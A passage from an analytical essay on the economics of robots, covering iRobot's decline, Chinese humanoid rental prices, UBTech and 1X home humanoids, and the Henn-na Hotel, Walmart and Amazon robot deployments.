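$$(x + d\cos\theta,\; y + d\sin\theta).$$

Each full turn of the lidar turret produces an outline of the room. After the robot moves a little, the software slides and rotates the new outline until it fits the old one, and the size of the shift gives the distance travelled. This works in the dark, but the beam covers only a thin horizontal slice at the height of the turret, so it passes over socks and cables. Many newer machines, including some of the 2026 Roombas, therefore use lidar to map the room and a camera to detect objects on the floor.

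Chinese makers widely adopted lidar around 2016, according to China Appliance, while some competitors kept using cameras for years. IDC's *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025) says iRobot resisted lidar for too long, and that its camera-based method was less consistent in real homes.

The other big change was the dock. Owners of early robot vacuums had to empty a small bin every few runs. A self-emptying dock sucks the dirt into a larger bag. Mopping docks also wash the mop pads, and some dry them with hot air. Near Lausanne, people kept using the Roomba only where it was worth the trouble of looking after it, so a dock should reduce abandonment as well as help sales. iRobot wasn't late with self-emptying, which it offered in 2018, but its first combined vacuum and mop came in late 2022, more than five years behind its rivals by Song's reckoning.

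### What brought iRobot down

Revenue fell by 24% in 2022 and 25% in 2023. The Amazon deal collapsed after that, and the tariffs that the company blames came in 2025, so neither can have been the original cause.

The US government announced a 46% tariff on goods from Vietnam, where iRobot's manufacturers built its US-bound robots, but eventually applied a rate of 20%. Wong estimates that the tariffs added more than $23 million to iRobot's costs in 2025. That is about 3% of its 2024 revenue and less than a tenth of its 2023 operating loss. But iRobot had only $24.8 million in cash left by late September 2025, so the tariffs could easily have determined when it ran out.

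iRobot took out the $200 million loan after two years of falling margins, to cover its funding shortfall while regulators reviewed the merger. The interest then made recovery harder. The debt resulted mostly from the losses, but it also made it possible for a supplier to end up owning the company.

**The blocked merger.** *‘It’s a cage match’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports an interview with Colin Angle, who co-founded iRobot and led it until its merger with Amazon failed. He calls the blocking of the deal a tragedy that the US brought on itself. Regulators had argued that Amazon could remove rival vacuums from its shop or charge their makers more for advertising. Amazon could certainly have paid iRobot's bills, but that doesn't explain why iRobot needed rescuing. A better version of Angle's complaint is that iRobot may have put off painful decisions because it expected a buyer. The merger process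 lasted nearly 18 months, and iRobot's own presentation dates its change of course to the new leadership that followed, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the company delayed for that reason.

**Rising costs and the end of the pandemic boom.** Manufacturing Dive attributes the 2021 peak partly to pandemic demand, so some decline was likely whatever iRobot did. The first drop in margins also had little to do with rivals. Gross margin fell by about nine points in 2021, and iRobot attributed roughly seven of those points to chips, shipping, raw materials and earlier tariffs.

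The remaining explanation, which IDC puts first, is that iRobot was late to adopt new technology and faced cheaper competitors. By December 2024 iRobot was acknowledging the technology problem, telling investors that it was "closing product and technology gaps with competitors". Its flagships cost over $1,000, about three times as much as comparable Chinese machines, according to Song. iRobot eventually cut its prices relative to its costs and added lidar. Wong says these steps revived demand while hurting margins, but US revenue still fell by 33% in the third quarter of 2025, which suggests that any revival was weak.

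**The Chinese market.** Angle mainly attributes iRobot's decline to China favouring its own companies. He says iRobot was briefly the leading maker of robot vacuums there, until the government decided that Chinese firms should win. Roborock and others could then grow large in a protected home market before competing abroad. This plausibly explains how the rivals' machines became so good and so cheap. It explains iRobot's decline less well, because iRobot also lost share in Europe and North America, where buyers freely chose the rivals' machines. Angle was also in charge during the years when iRobot stuck to cameras, so he has a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the Chinese government. He does admit that iRobot fell behind on mopping.

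Competition from better-equipped and cheaper machines probably hurt Roomba most, in addition to rising costs. Debt and tariffs mattered more for the timing.

### Did owners buy again?

The argument from boredom also requires that people who had owned a robot vacuum didn't want another. Figures on replacement purchases would settle this, but makers rarely publish them. The closest available are in iRobot's 2021 slides, where existing customers accounted for 28% of revenue in 2019 and 32% in 2020. Those shares include accessories and other products, so replacement robots were at most a third of revenue, and probably much less.

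The low share of revenue from existing customers doesn't necessarily mean that few owners came back, because a young product with many first-time buyers would have the same low share even if its owners were loyal. The change from one year to the next is more informative. Multiplying the shares by total revenue gives about $340 million from existing customers in 2019 and $458 million in 2020, a rise of 35%. Revenue from new customers rose by about 11%. These numbers don't prove lasting loyalty, since there were more existing owners by 2020 and the pandemic kept people at home. Still, they would be surprising if owners were getting bored. The later figures in the series, which climb to 41% by 2024, are forecasts from before the collapse.

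The same slides report a "utilization" rate of 90%, meaning the share of robots that their owners used at least once in the following quarter. If one robot in ten really dropped out every quarter, the share still running after a year would be

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66,$$

which makes the abandonment rate $a$ about 34% a year, not far from the rough 40% for the Lausanne homes. This is probably too high, because some owners who skip a quarter start again (as one Atlanta household did), and some of the missing robots will have broken. One run in three months is also a very low bar for counting a robot as used, which pushes the error the other way. It is a company's own figure in a presentation meant to attract investors, and I wouldn't build much on it.

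The growth of the whole market is better evidence against boredom as the cause of iRobot's decline, since Roborock's customers should have grown bored too. But the IDC figures above cover 2025, so they don't show whether the whole market shrank in 2022, when iRobot's revenue first fell.

### The newest machine or the best value?

IDC writes that the established brand lost to faster innovation, and also that buyers are getting more capability at lower prices. The effects of innovation and price are hard to separate because the Chinese makers offered newer technology at lower prices.

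Between 2016 and 2020, iRobot's revenue more than doubled, from $656 million to $1,430 million, even though it didn't use lidar, which was already common among Chinese makers. Buyers weren't simply choosing the most advanced machine, and a well-known brand with good distribution could sell a different and arguably older technology for years. Vacuum cleaners differ in this respect from speech recognition software, which in Kurzweil's experience nobody would take even as a gift once it was two generations old.

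Meanwhile lidar got cheaper as Chinese suppliers scaled up, and it moved into mid-priced and entry-level machines, so buyers no longer had to pay extra for it. This supports the view that markets reward the best value more than the view that they reward the newest technology, though technology is a large part of the value, since a cheap robot that gets lost isn't a good buy.

"Newest" is also ambiguous. In 2021 iRobot launched a Roomba that recognised and avoided objects on the floor, betting that clever software would set the company apart. By that measure it was an innovator, but the features it invested in didn't make up for the missing mop and the higher price.

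The case supports step 2 of the reply from the market, that a firm which falls behind loses its customers, though the loss took years. It supports step 1, that buyers prefer the more capable machine, only when the prices are close. The doubters are right that selling popular robots can be a poor business. Roborock's revenue reached a record in 2025 while its net profit fell sharply, according to China Appliance. But when a maker failed, its product stayed on the market because a competitor with a factory wanted the brand.

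Makers are trying the newest-technology theory again with several 2026 flagships that have a robotic arm for picking things up off the floor. But going by the Chinese customs figures, the average robot vacuum exported in early 2026 was worth about $206 before retail markup, so most buyers are still buying much simpler models.

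## Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026: rents, orders and deliveries

People can keep using robot vacuums after the novelty fades because floors keep getting dirty. Humanoid robots, which have a head, two arms and usually two legs, have so far generated much of their revenue by drawing crowds, so fading interest should reduce demand for them more. China's rental market is a good place to look for this effect because customers there hire humanoids by the day and don't book again if they get bored.

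### Rents since the 2025 gala

In early 2025, humanoids made by the Hangzhou company Unitree danced on the Spring Festival Gala, Chinese state television's New Year show. Event organisers wanted the same robots, but few were available, and daily rents reached 10,000 to 30,000 yuan (about $1,450 to $4,400), according to 蔡 (2026), in *人形机器人日租从万元跌到千元 机器人租赁走向“量增价跌”*. By December, rents had dropped to 3,000 to 5,000 yuan, according to Zhang (2025), in *China’s AgiBot Launches Robot Leasing Platform With Daily Rates Up to USD14,227*.

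Reported daily rents for 2026 differ widely. People's Daily Online's *Robot rentals are transitioning from a niche novelty to a mainstream service* (2026) describes a fall to just over 100 yuan, but its own example, a firm in Guizhou, charges 4,000. Li's *Robot rentals set path for mass-market adoption* (2026) gives roughly 3,000 as typical. A CNN report, republished by ChinaTechNews as *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026), gives 3,500 as the lowest price on one large platform, while 凤凰网's *机器人租金大跳水* (2026) found an online listing that started at 289.

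Most of these figures are compatible once we sort them by date, model and what the customer gets:

| When | What the customer gets | Yuan a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | A humanoid, model not given | 10,000–30,000 | 蔡 |
| May 2025 | A humanoid from one Hangzhou firm | 5,000 on holidays, 4,000 off season | 蔡 |
| December 2025 | A mainstream humanoid | 3,000–5,000 | Zhang |
| March 2026 | A Unitree or AgiBot humanoid with operator and safety staff | 4,000 | People's Daily Online |
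| May 2026 | Unitree's basic G1 | 2,500–3,500 | Li |
| May 2026 | Unitree's U2, which dances | About 4,000 | Li |
| June 2026 | A humanoid with delivery and operator | From 3,500 | ChinaTechNews |
| October 2026 | G1 | About 2,000 | 蔡 |
| October 2026 | U2 | About 3,000 | 蔡 |
| October 2026 | A Unitree humanoid, starting price | From 289 | 凤凰网 |

The cheapest offers usually exclude part of the service. Chen, who rents out robots in Hangzhou, told 蔡 that he charges separately for an operator and for a performance. Some of the lowest prices are for robot dogs, which the retailer JD rents from 164 yuan a day. Others are promotions. The rental platform Botshare offers two hours with a robot for 1 yuan in ten cities, which it can afford because it announced seven funding rounds in 2026, as 姚 (2026) reports in *有公司一年七轮融资，机器人租赁火了！资本正从投硬件转向重服务*. The highest prices are no more informative. At its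 launch, Botshare advertised a "sports competition" package with two robot dogs for up to 99,800 yuan a day.

The fall is smaller when the same model is compared over time. Between May and October 2026, the rent for a U2 fell by about 25% and the rent for a G1 by between 20% and 43%. The steepest drop came much earlier. Chen remembers a rate of 5,000 yuan over the May Day holiday of 2025, so rents had at least halved within a few months of the gala. The tenfold fall reported in headlines comes from comparing rents in that brief period of scarcity with the cheapest offers of 2026.

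### How long a rented robot takes to pay for itself

Even a modest fall is painful for someone who bought a robot to rent it out. If the robot costs $P$, the rent is $r$ and each booking costs the owner $c$ in labour and transport, the robot pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{P}{r-c}$$

bookings. The G1 sells from 99,000 yuan, according to IT之家's *王兴兴：宇树 G1 已累计生产下线约 1-2 万台，是全球最畅销的人形机器人* (2026). Call it 100,000. At 10,000 yuan a day, the owner recovers that in ten days, if we ignore costs.

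The costs matter more as the rent falls. Li reports that many firms still send a technician with every robot. Chen charges 300 yuan a day for an operator, which gives a rough idea of the wage. If transport adds 200 to 300 yuan (a guess), an owner charging 1,000 yuan in rent keeps 400 to 500 from each booking and needs 200 to 250 bookings to break even. A tenfold cut in rent has raised the number of bookings needed by a factor of 20 to 25, because the technician costs the same as before. At 2,000 yuan, which is closer to what a G1 rented for in October, about 70 bookings are enough.

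Botshare's early figures give some idea of how long that takes. Zhang said the platform had just over 1,000 robots at its launch in December 2025, and Li said it averaged more than 200 orders a day. If every order took one robot for one day, each robot would work about one day in five, or 73 days a year. The owner of a G1 would then need about a year to break even at 2,000 yuan, and around three years at 1,000. The real wait may be shorter, because many customers hire two or four robots at once and owners can find work outside the platform, but three years is a long time to depend on one machine when newer models keep undercutting it.

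### Fading interest or more robots?

Rents fall when customers lose interest or when more robots come onto the market. To tell which happened, we need data on bookings, which should fall if interest is fading and rise if supply is the cause.

The supply of humanoid robots grew in 2025 and 2026. Unitree and its Shanghai rival AgiBot each shipped over 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*. 蔡 reports that AgiBot had built 15,000 robots in total by June 2026, and that Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids by August.

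Bookings seem to have grown too, though the evidence is patchy and comes mostly from holidays. People's Daily Online reports that many rental firms had no robots free for the first five days of the 2026 lunar year. A shop in Shenzhen told state television that orders had clearly risen in September (relayed in 钛媒体's *行业预计2026年中国机器人租赁市场规模将增超900%*). 凤凰网 counts several thousand robots, some rented and some bought, working at tourist sites, shops and similar places over the National Day holiday in October.

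The order figures for Botshare don't fit together well. AgiBot helped set up the company, which English-language reports also call Sharebot or Qingtian Rent. More than 200 orders a day would add up to over 4,200 in the first three weeks. The company then expected more than 5,000 orders for the Spring Festival holiday in February, but CNN reported a total of just over 5,500 for the first three months. Either holiday orders fell well short of the forecast, or the counts cover different kinds of orders.

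A widely repeated forecast from the research firm iiMedia has the Chinese robot rental market growing from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. At 2,500 yuan a day, 10 billion yuan pays for 4 million rental days, or about 11,000 humanoids rented every day of the year, including quiet weekdays. That would be roughly a fifth of all the humanoids shipped worldwide since the start of 2025. The forecast must include many other kinds of robots, or it is far too high. China's 153,000 registered robot rental businesses are also weak evidence of a large humanoid rental market, because there are about three times as many of these firms as humanoids shipped in that period, so most of them can't own one.

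The number of robots and the number of bookings both rose, which suggests that rents fell mainly because supply grew, at least after the first months of 2025. But interest has also faded. Zhao Xiaohong, who bought eight humanoids to rent out in Jiangsu province, told CNN that people feel fatigue "when the technology stagnates and stops advancing" and the market is full of similar robots. Chen's customers mostly ask whether the robot can dance or pose for photos, and few will pay for anything made to order. iiMedia's chief analyst, Zhang Yi, told 姚 that customers are still trying out something new and that there is no regular demand yet.

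The best check on whether people tire of rented robots would be the share of customers who rent again, but rental firms don't seem to publish it. Even that figure could mislead, because the customer and the audience are different people. A shopping centre may hire a dancing robot only once, and its visitors may tire of it by the afternoon, but the owner can then take it to a town that hasn't seen one. People's Daily Online reports that rentals are spreading from the biggest Chinese cities to smaller ones, as we would expect if owners were looking for new audiences. Moving to new places can keep the business going for years, though the number of towns is limited.

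Theme parks can do well with robots that interest each visitor for only one day, because new visitors arrive every day. In September 2026 AgiBot placed over 300 robots in a park and hotels run by the Chimelong group in Zhuhai, where they give shows, answer questions and play table tennis with visitors. AgiBot stressed that Chimelong had bought the robots, not rented them, according to HK01's *長隆直擊｜智元推具身智能項目 逾300部人形機械人進駐樂園* (2026). Some of the robots stalled in conversation because of the noise, and one fell over in a sparring show and stayed down.

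Shops are in a weaker position, as with the wine-selling robot described earlier. From 28 September, 100 AgiBot humanoids worked as sales assistants in shops of the cookware brand Aishida, and average sales rose 39% in a three-day trial, according to 聯合新聞網's *人形機器人在賣場「導購」業績如何*. A human assistant in one shop said that many customers had come specially for the robot. If novelty drove the increase, a three-day trial would overstate the lasting effect, and sales in the same shops six months later would be far more informative.

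### UBTech's 13,361 pre-orders

Renting a robot for an afternoon is a cheap way to satisfy curiosity, but living with one costs much more. A heavily publicised attempt to sell humanoids for the home has gone badly so far.

UBTech, a robot maker listed in Hong Kong, launched its U1 series on 30 June 2026. The U1 is a life-size companion with silicone skin, a moving face and conversation software. The half-body Lite costs 119,800 yuan, the full-body Pro 169,800, and the top model 880,000 for the female version or 990,000 for the male, according to 杜 (2026) in *能做心理疗愈 颜值帅气大方 优必选超仿生人形机器人订单破万*. None of the models does housework. The Pro can't walk by itself and runs for two to four hours on a charge, as HK01 reports in *全球首款全尺寸超仿生機械人售價¥17萬 主打情感陪伴模樣可定製* (2026).

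UBTech reported 13,361 orders for its U1 humanoid by launch day, after four weeks of pre-orders. The company had sold only 1,079 full-size humanoids in all of 2025 (王, 2026, *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万*). Management pledged to deliver at least 10,000 U1s within the year, The Standard reports, but in September the founder, Zhou Jian, said the number might be only 1,500 to 2,000, which is 11% to 15% of the orders.

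UBTech mostly blames production limits, but the economist Pan Helin told The Standard's sister paper that poor-quality pre-orders and weak demand were more likely causes. The terms of sale support his view. According to Geekweek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie*, customers paid a refundable deposit of a few thousand yuan, and UBTech hasn't said how many went on to pay the full price. Because the deposit was refundable, the 13,361 orders may mostly reflect curiosity.

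Production may still have been slow. In late September a customer service agent for UBTech's online shop said the robots were on pre-sale and hadn't shipped yet. The company replied the same day that it was already delivering in batches, in order of booking, as 杨 reports in *独家|仿生机器人交付延期* (2026). The realistic skin and face may well be harder to mass-produce than an ordinary robot body.

But in November UBTech agreed to supply 400 U1 Pros to the car dealer Yongda before the end of the year, according to ChinaTechNews' *UBTECH Seals Deal to Supply 400 Bionic Humanoid Robots* (2026). It would be odd for UBTech to promise a dealer 400 robots within weeks if more than 10,000 households were already waiting and ready to pay. This isn't proof, because Yongda was among the first customers and may already have had a place in the queue, but Pan's explanation still seems better.

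Yongda will use its robots for demonstrations, promotion and customer service, and the two companies also plan to sell and lease robots to the public. Those 400 robots would make up at least a fifth of the deliveries Zhou expects, and no household ordered them. Although the robot was designed to keep lonely people company, it has mostly gone to businesses that want to attract visitors. The other customers named by The Standard are a second car dealer and a South Korean robot park.

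Almost no household has had a U1 long enough to tire of it, so the complaints so far should not be read as boredom. They concern the price, the battery, the stiff expressions and the slow replies, and resemble the disappointment of people near Lausanne who expected too much of their Roomba. DoNews' *优必选周剑：超仿生机器人订单破万，最低11.98万起* (2026) asked in July whether owners would keep using the robot once the novelty wore off, and it is too early to know. Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July forbid such services from encouraging emotional dependence, which removes one obvious way of keeping people interested.

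Price may matter more than interest. The Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering small personal humanoids on 1 October, priced from 19,999 yuan, a sixth of the price of the cheapest U1. It finished building its 10,000th on 8 November, two weeks after its 5,000th, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. PrimeBOT's statement doesn't show how many people have bought one.

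Households can also avoid the purchase price by renting. One Chinese maker charges 3,000 yuan a month for a household-service robot that costs over 20,000 yuan to build, as Liu reports in *Renting robots, by the month* (2026). By August customers had booked its robots through December, according to China Money Network's *China’s Robot Rental Market on the Rise Amid Industrial Growth* (2026). It is hard to judge demand from these bookings without knowing how many robots the firm owns. Such makers also want the data from people's homes, so they may accept a rent that doesn't cover their costs.

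### NEO and its remote operators

The American company 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores. Buyers can pay $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months (Merritt, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, 2026). NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft body.

When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot through every task. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early press test under remote control, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

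1X has made the remote operator part of the product, under the name Expert Mode. The intended routine is this:

1. NEO does the basic tasks it already knows without help.
2. For anything else, the owner books a session with an operator, who works for 1X in the United States.
3. The owner lets the operator in by voice or phone, and rings of light on NEO's head change colour while someone is connected.
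4. The operator sees the home through cameras in the head and guides NEO through the task.
5. 1X uses the session to train the software, so that NEO should need less help next time.

The company promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms as off limits to the operator. Marking a bathroom as off limits also keeps NEO out, so the robot can't clean it.

NEO had barely reached its market by late 2026. In July, Mielnik predicted in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) that it would reach American homes at the end of the year. The order page was still taking refundable $200 deposits in October, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. By November the Californian factory was producing robots, but customers elsewhere would have to wait until 2027 at the earliest. 1X doesn't seem to have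 published how many NEOs it has delivered or how much of their work the operators do, and there is a lack of detailed accounts from paying owners.

Whether the subscription makes money will depend largely on how much of the work the operators do. If an operator costs $25 an hour (an invented but plausible figure), the $499 monthly fee covers about 20 hours of work, or 40 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot. 1X also loses income if bored subscribers cancel, whereas a buyer has already paid. In the home studies, play and curiosity had mostly faded within two months. The six-month minimum lasts well beyond that, so the first renewals should be a good test of whether people find NEO useful.

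### How many humanoids, and who buys them

Estimates of the number of humanoids shipped vary by a factor of two. Chan cites the research firm Omdia's estimate of just over 13,000 worldwide in 2025. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) cites the news agency Xinhua's count of 14,400 from Chinese makers alone. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares estimates from two research firms, Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global, with one from a Chinese industry alliance. 钛媒体 relays an even higher figure from Chinese state television.

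| Period | Who counted | Which robots | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | Worldwide | Over 13,000 |
| 2025 | Xinhua | Chinese makers | 14,400 |
| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint | Worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| January–June 2026 | Industry alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| January–June 2026 | State television | Chinese makers | Over 40,000 |
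| January–September 2026 | Counterpoint | Worldwide | Over 38,000 |

Shipment counts probably differ in what they include as a humanoid and when they treat a robot as shipped, but all show rapid growth. Counterpoint's total for the first half is nearly four times that of a year earlier, and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives its third-quarter count as more than 16,000. Chinese officials expect the country to produce over 100,000 humanoids in 2026, but production figures can include robots still in warehouses.

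AgiBot accounted for 28.8% of global humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter, Unitree for 26.1% and UBTech for 19.8%, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). AgiBot's share was about 4,600 robots. It had shipped 9,700 in the first half, or an average of 4,850 a quarter, so its shipments had stopped growing for the moment. UBTech's share was about 3,200 robots, nearly three times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in all of 2025.

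Few buyers are households. Hindustan Times reports a Counterpoint estimate that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Chan cites Morgan Stanley's finding that state-owned companies placed many of China's orders in 2025, for power plants, data centres and entertainment. In the third quarter of 2026, most of the growth came from parks, shops and reception desks. Factories and warehouses were still running trials, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

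Demand for humanoids for data collection and research is circular, because companies buy them to train better humanoids, often with investors' money. AgiBot runs a "data factory" where people steer robots through tasks in mock rooms, including a convenience store. This demand doesn't depend on novelty, so boredom can't reduce it, but it could vanish quickly if investors stopped believing that the training would lead to a useful product.

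The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. Part of the drop reflects a change in what people buy. The G1, a 127-centimetre robot that sells for less than 100,000 yuan, came out in May 2024 and lowered the 2025 average without making any older model cheaper. Despite the lower prices, Unitree's net profit more than tripled to 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and its revenue grew 56% to 1.8 billion, although both figures include its robot dogs.

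### Too few buyers, or early buyers?

One reading of this evidence is that makers can build far more humanoids than anyone has a use for. China had over 140 humanoid makers in 2025, and its government warned of a bubble. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026 but had orders for about 1,000. The U1 also fits this reading well. Ai Lin, who owns a rental business in Hangzhou, told CNN that today's humanoids are "basically oversized toys".

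The other reading is that early buyers are paying for a product that is improving fast, as the first buyers of Kurzweil's speech software did. The American company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they hadn't seen before. The same system without Figure's new data on human behaviour completed 9%. These are the company's own results, and 56% is still poor for a household appliance. At that rate, if each chore succeeds independently, a robot would finish three out of three only about 18% of the time. But further improvement on that scale would make current complaints about humanoids out of date fairly soon.

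Sales have also beaten at least one forecast. Around June 2026, Morgan Stanley expected about 28,000 sales in China for the whole year. By the end of September, Counterpoint had counted 38,000 shipments worldwide, nearly all of them from Chinese makers. The comparison is rough because some of those robots went abroad, but it makes a general shortage of buyers unlikely.

However, fast improvement doesn't always help sales, because someone who expects a much better robot next year has a good reason to wait, or to rent in the meantime. iiMedia lists rapid updates among the main reasons customers rent. Sales figures don't distinguish a household waiting for the next model from one with no interest in robots, and the reply from the market tends to leave this out.

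The two readings seem to fit different groups of buyers. Households are very curious but have shown little willingness to pay U1 prices. Parks and shops are buying in quantity, but partly for the novelty, so their demand could fade even though they have no feelings about the machines. The best signs of lasting demand are small. IT之家 reports that Booster Robotics, which sells cheap programmable humanoids to schools, developers and robot competitions, gets repeat orders from institutions. Galbot's robots have moved from a pilot to daily operation in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, doing work that didn't depend on its novelty.

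Humanoids have displaced few people so far, partly because many of them come with a human helper. Rental firms send technicians, 1X employs operators, and a cleaning service in Beijing sends a human cleaner along with its robot. At Chimelong, AgiBot provides one operator for every three robots, or about 100 people for 300 machines, and its long-term target is one for every ten.

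## Robots at work: a hotel, a supermarket chain and Amazon's warehouses

Customers' boredom should matter most to a firm whose customers deal with its robots directly. Guests at Japan's Henn-na Hotel had to deal with robots, Walmart shoppers only passed them in the aisles, and Amazon customers never see the ones that fetch their parcels.

### The Henn-na Hotel

The hotel, whose name means "strange", opened in 2015 next to a theme park in south-western Japan. Robots were its attraction, but its founder, Hideo Sawada, also wanted them to save labour. Gizmodo reports that he intended them to make up 90% of the staff. According to Inquirer Technology's *Japan hotel fires ‘annoying’ robot staff and replaces them with humans* (2019), the hotel aimed to be the most efficient in the world and to cope with a shortage of workers.

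The hotel started with about 80 robots and increased the number to 243. Early guests responded well to the robots, so the hotel added some mainly to entertain them rather than to save labour, including human-shaped and dog-shaped dancers in the lobby, according to The Real Deal (2019). By January 2019, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the hotel, it had withdrawn more than half of its robots.

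The robots with practical jobs did them badly. These are the main faults that The Real Deal, Hotel Management Network and Best Practice AI describe:

| Robot | Job | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Churi, a doll in each room | Answering guests' questions | Couldn't say when the theme park opened, struggled with accents, and kept waking a guest because it took his snoring for a request |
| Dinosaurs and humanoids at the front desk | Check-in | Couldn't answer questions about local attractions or getting to the airport, and needed a person on hand to register passports |
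| Luggage carriers | Taking bags to rooms | Couldn't reach every room, and broke down when wet |

The robots created more work than they saved, and human staff had to put in extra overtime. In a *Journal* quote repeated by Blooloop, one employee said the job became easier once guests stopped calling for help with the robots. Sawada concluded that there are places where robots "aren't needed—or just annoy people".

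Boredom explains little of what happened, although people often cite the hotel as proof that the public tires of robots. The guest with the snoring problem stayed for one night, and a hotel's guests keep changing, as a theme park's visitors do. Guests complained about robots that failed at their jobs. Some were also frustrated that Churi couldn't keep up with Siri and Alexa, the voice assistants from Apple and Amazon, which fits the claim that buyers prefer the more capable machine.

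The robots' novelty probably also did harm, because the first guests' enthusiasm encouraged the hotel to buy more before it knew whether the existing ones saved any work. If the hotel removed only slightly more than half of its robots, around 120 remained, still more than on opening day.

### Walmart's shelf scanners

Bossa Nova Robotics supplied Walmart with robots about six feet tall that drove along the aisles and used cameras to find empty shelves and misplaced products. They worked in about 500 of Walmart's 4,700 US stores, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Gives Walking Papers to Inventory Tracking Robots*. In January 2020 Walmart planned to have them in 1,000 stores, but in November it ended the contract after five years of working with the company.

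Walmart said little about why. A spokeswoman called the robots "one idea we tried in roughly 500 stores", as BloombergQuint's *Walmart’s Robot Revolution Takes Detour as Partnership Ends* reports. The specific reasons come from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Das (2020), in *Walmart Reportedly Cancels Program To Deploy Shelf-Scanning Robots*, summarises them:

- Walmart had found other solutions, often simpler, that worked just as well.
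- Online orders had grown, so more workers were walking the aisles to collect goods, and they could spot empty shelves on the way.
- John Furner, who ran Walmart's US business, was concerned about how shoppers might react to a robot in the aisle.

Of the three reasons, only Furner's involves shoppers' feelings, and he worried that they might dislike the robots, not that they would get bored with them. The other two would apply even if shoppers never saw the robots. A robot saved Walmart much less labour once workers were walking past the same shelves anyway.

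Bossa Nova's chief executive, Sarjoun Skaff, defended his technology in Fierce Electronics' *Walmart fires store robots, but Bossa Nova remains bullish*. He said that its software "works as well on robots as with fixed cameras". That could help sell the software, but it also gives customers a reason not to pay for the robot. As with Bartneck's gauge in the power plant, they may buy a sensor instead.

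Bossa Nova reportedly laid off half its staff (IBTimes, *Walmart’s Robotic Sidekicks Get The Boot, Partner Bossa Nova Takes A Hit*). Demand from firms isn't necessarily steadier than demand from consumers, because a single large customer can take away most of a robot maker's market with one decision, while households abandon robots one at a time.

### When a firm buys a robot

Both decisions fit a simple rule. A firm buys a robot when the yearly savings on labour, $L$, plus the yearly value of any extra output, $G$, exceed the yearly cost of purchase, upkeep and supervision:

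$$L + G > \frac{P}{T} + U + H.$$

Here $P$ is the price, $T$ the number of years the robot lasts, $U$ the yearly upkeep, and $H$ the yearly cost of the people who feed, watch and rescue it. The rule leaves out interest on the purchase price, so it slightly understates what robots cost.

$H$ grew larger than $L$ at the Henn-na Hotel, and $L$ shrank at Walmart when the aisles filled with workers. Customers' boredom can affect the decision only by changing $G$, and only when the extra output depends on the robot being new, as with the robot dancers in the hotel lobby.

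*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, describes a robot that Amazon has tested for putting products into tall fabric shelves. A person checks the incoming products and places them on a conveyor that supplies three robots. Each robot grips an item between two paddles, pushes the products already on the shelf aside with a thin metal plank, and slides the new one in. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor.

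Hudson and colleagues give no prices, so the dollar figures in this example are invented. Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour, and a robot costs $400,000, lasts eight years and runs for 6,000 hours a year. The robot does about 92% (224/243) of the work one person would do in the same number of hours.

| Yearly item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labour saved | $138,300 |
| Purchase, spread over eight years | −$50,000 |
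| Upkeep | −$25,000 |
| A third of the cost of the person feeding the robots | −$50,000 |
| Left over | $13,300 |

The firm should buy the robot if nobody has to step in when it fails, but of 100,000 attempts that Hudson and colleagues analysed, about 86% succeeded. Another 9% were unproductive, meaning the robot couldn't fit the item in, kept hold of it and sent it back for another try. The remaining 4.83% ended in a defect, usually a product on the floor.

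To stow 224 items an hour at that success rate, the robot needs about 261 attempts, of which 12.6 end in a defect. If a person takes 30 seconds to fix each defect, the fixes take 6.3 minutes an hour and cost about $15,750 a year, which turns the surplus of $13,300 into a loss of about $2,450. The robot stops being worth buying if each fix takes more than about 25 seconds.

A faster robot can need much more help and still break even. Amazon designed the system to stow 300 items an hour. At that speed, with the same defect rate and costs, the firm would break even if each rescue took about 86 seconds. Increasing the speed by a third more than triples the break-even rescue time, so a robot that loses money now may be worth buying after a fairly modest improvement.

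Robots can also make the people around them more productive. Hudson and colleagues estimate that workers would stow 4.5% faster overall if robots filled the top rows, because nobody would need a stepladder. If each robot sped up three workers (another invented number), the gain would be worth about $20,000 a year, enough to turn the loss in the example back into a profit even if the robot itself worked no better.

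### Amazon's million robots

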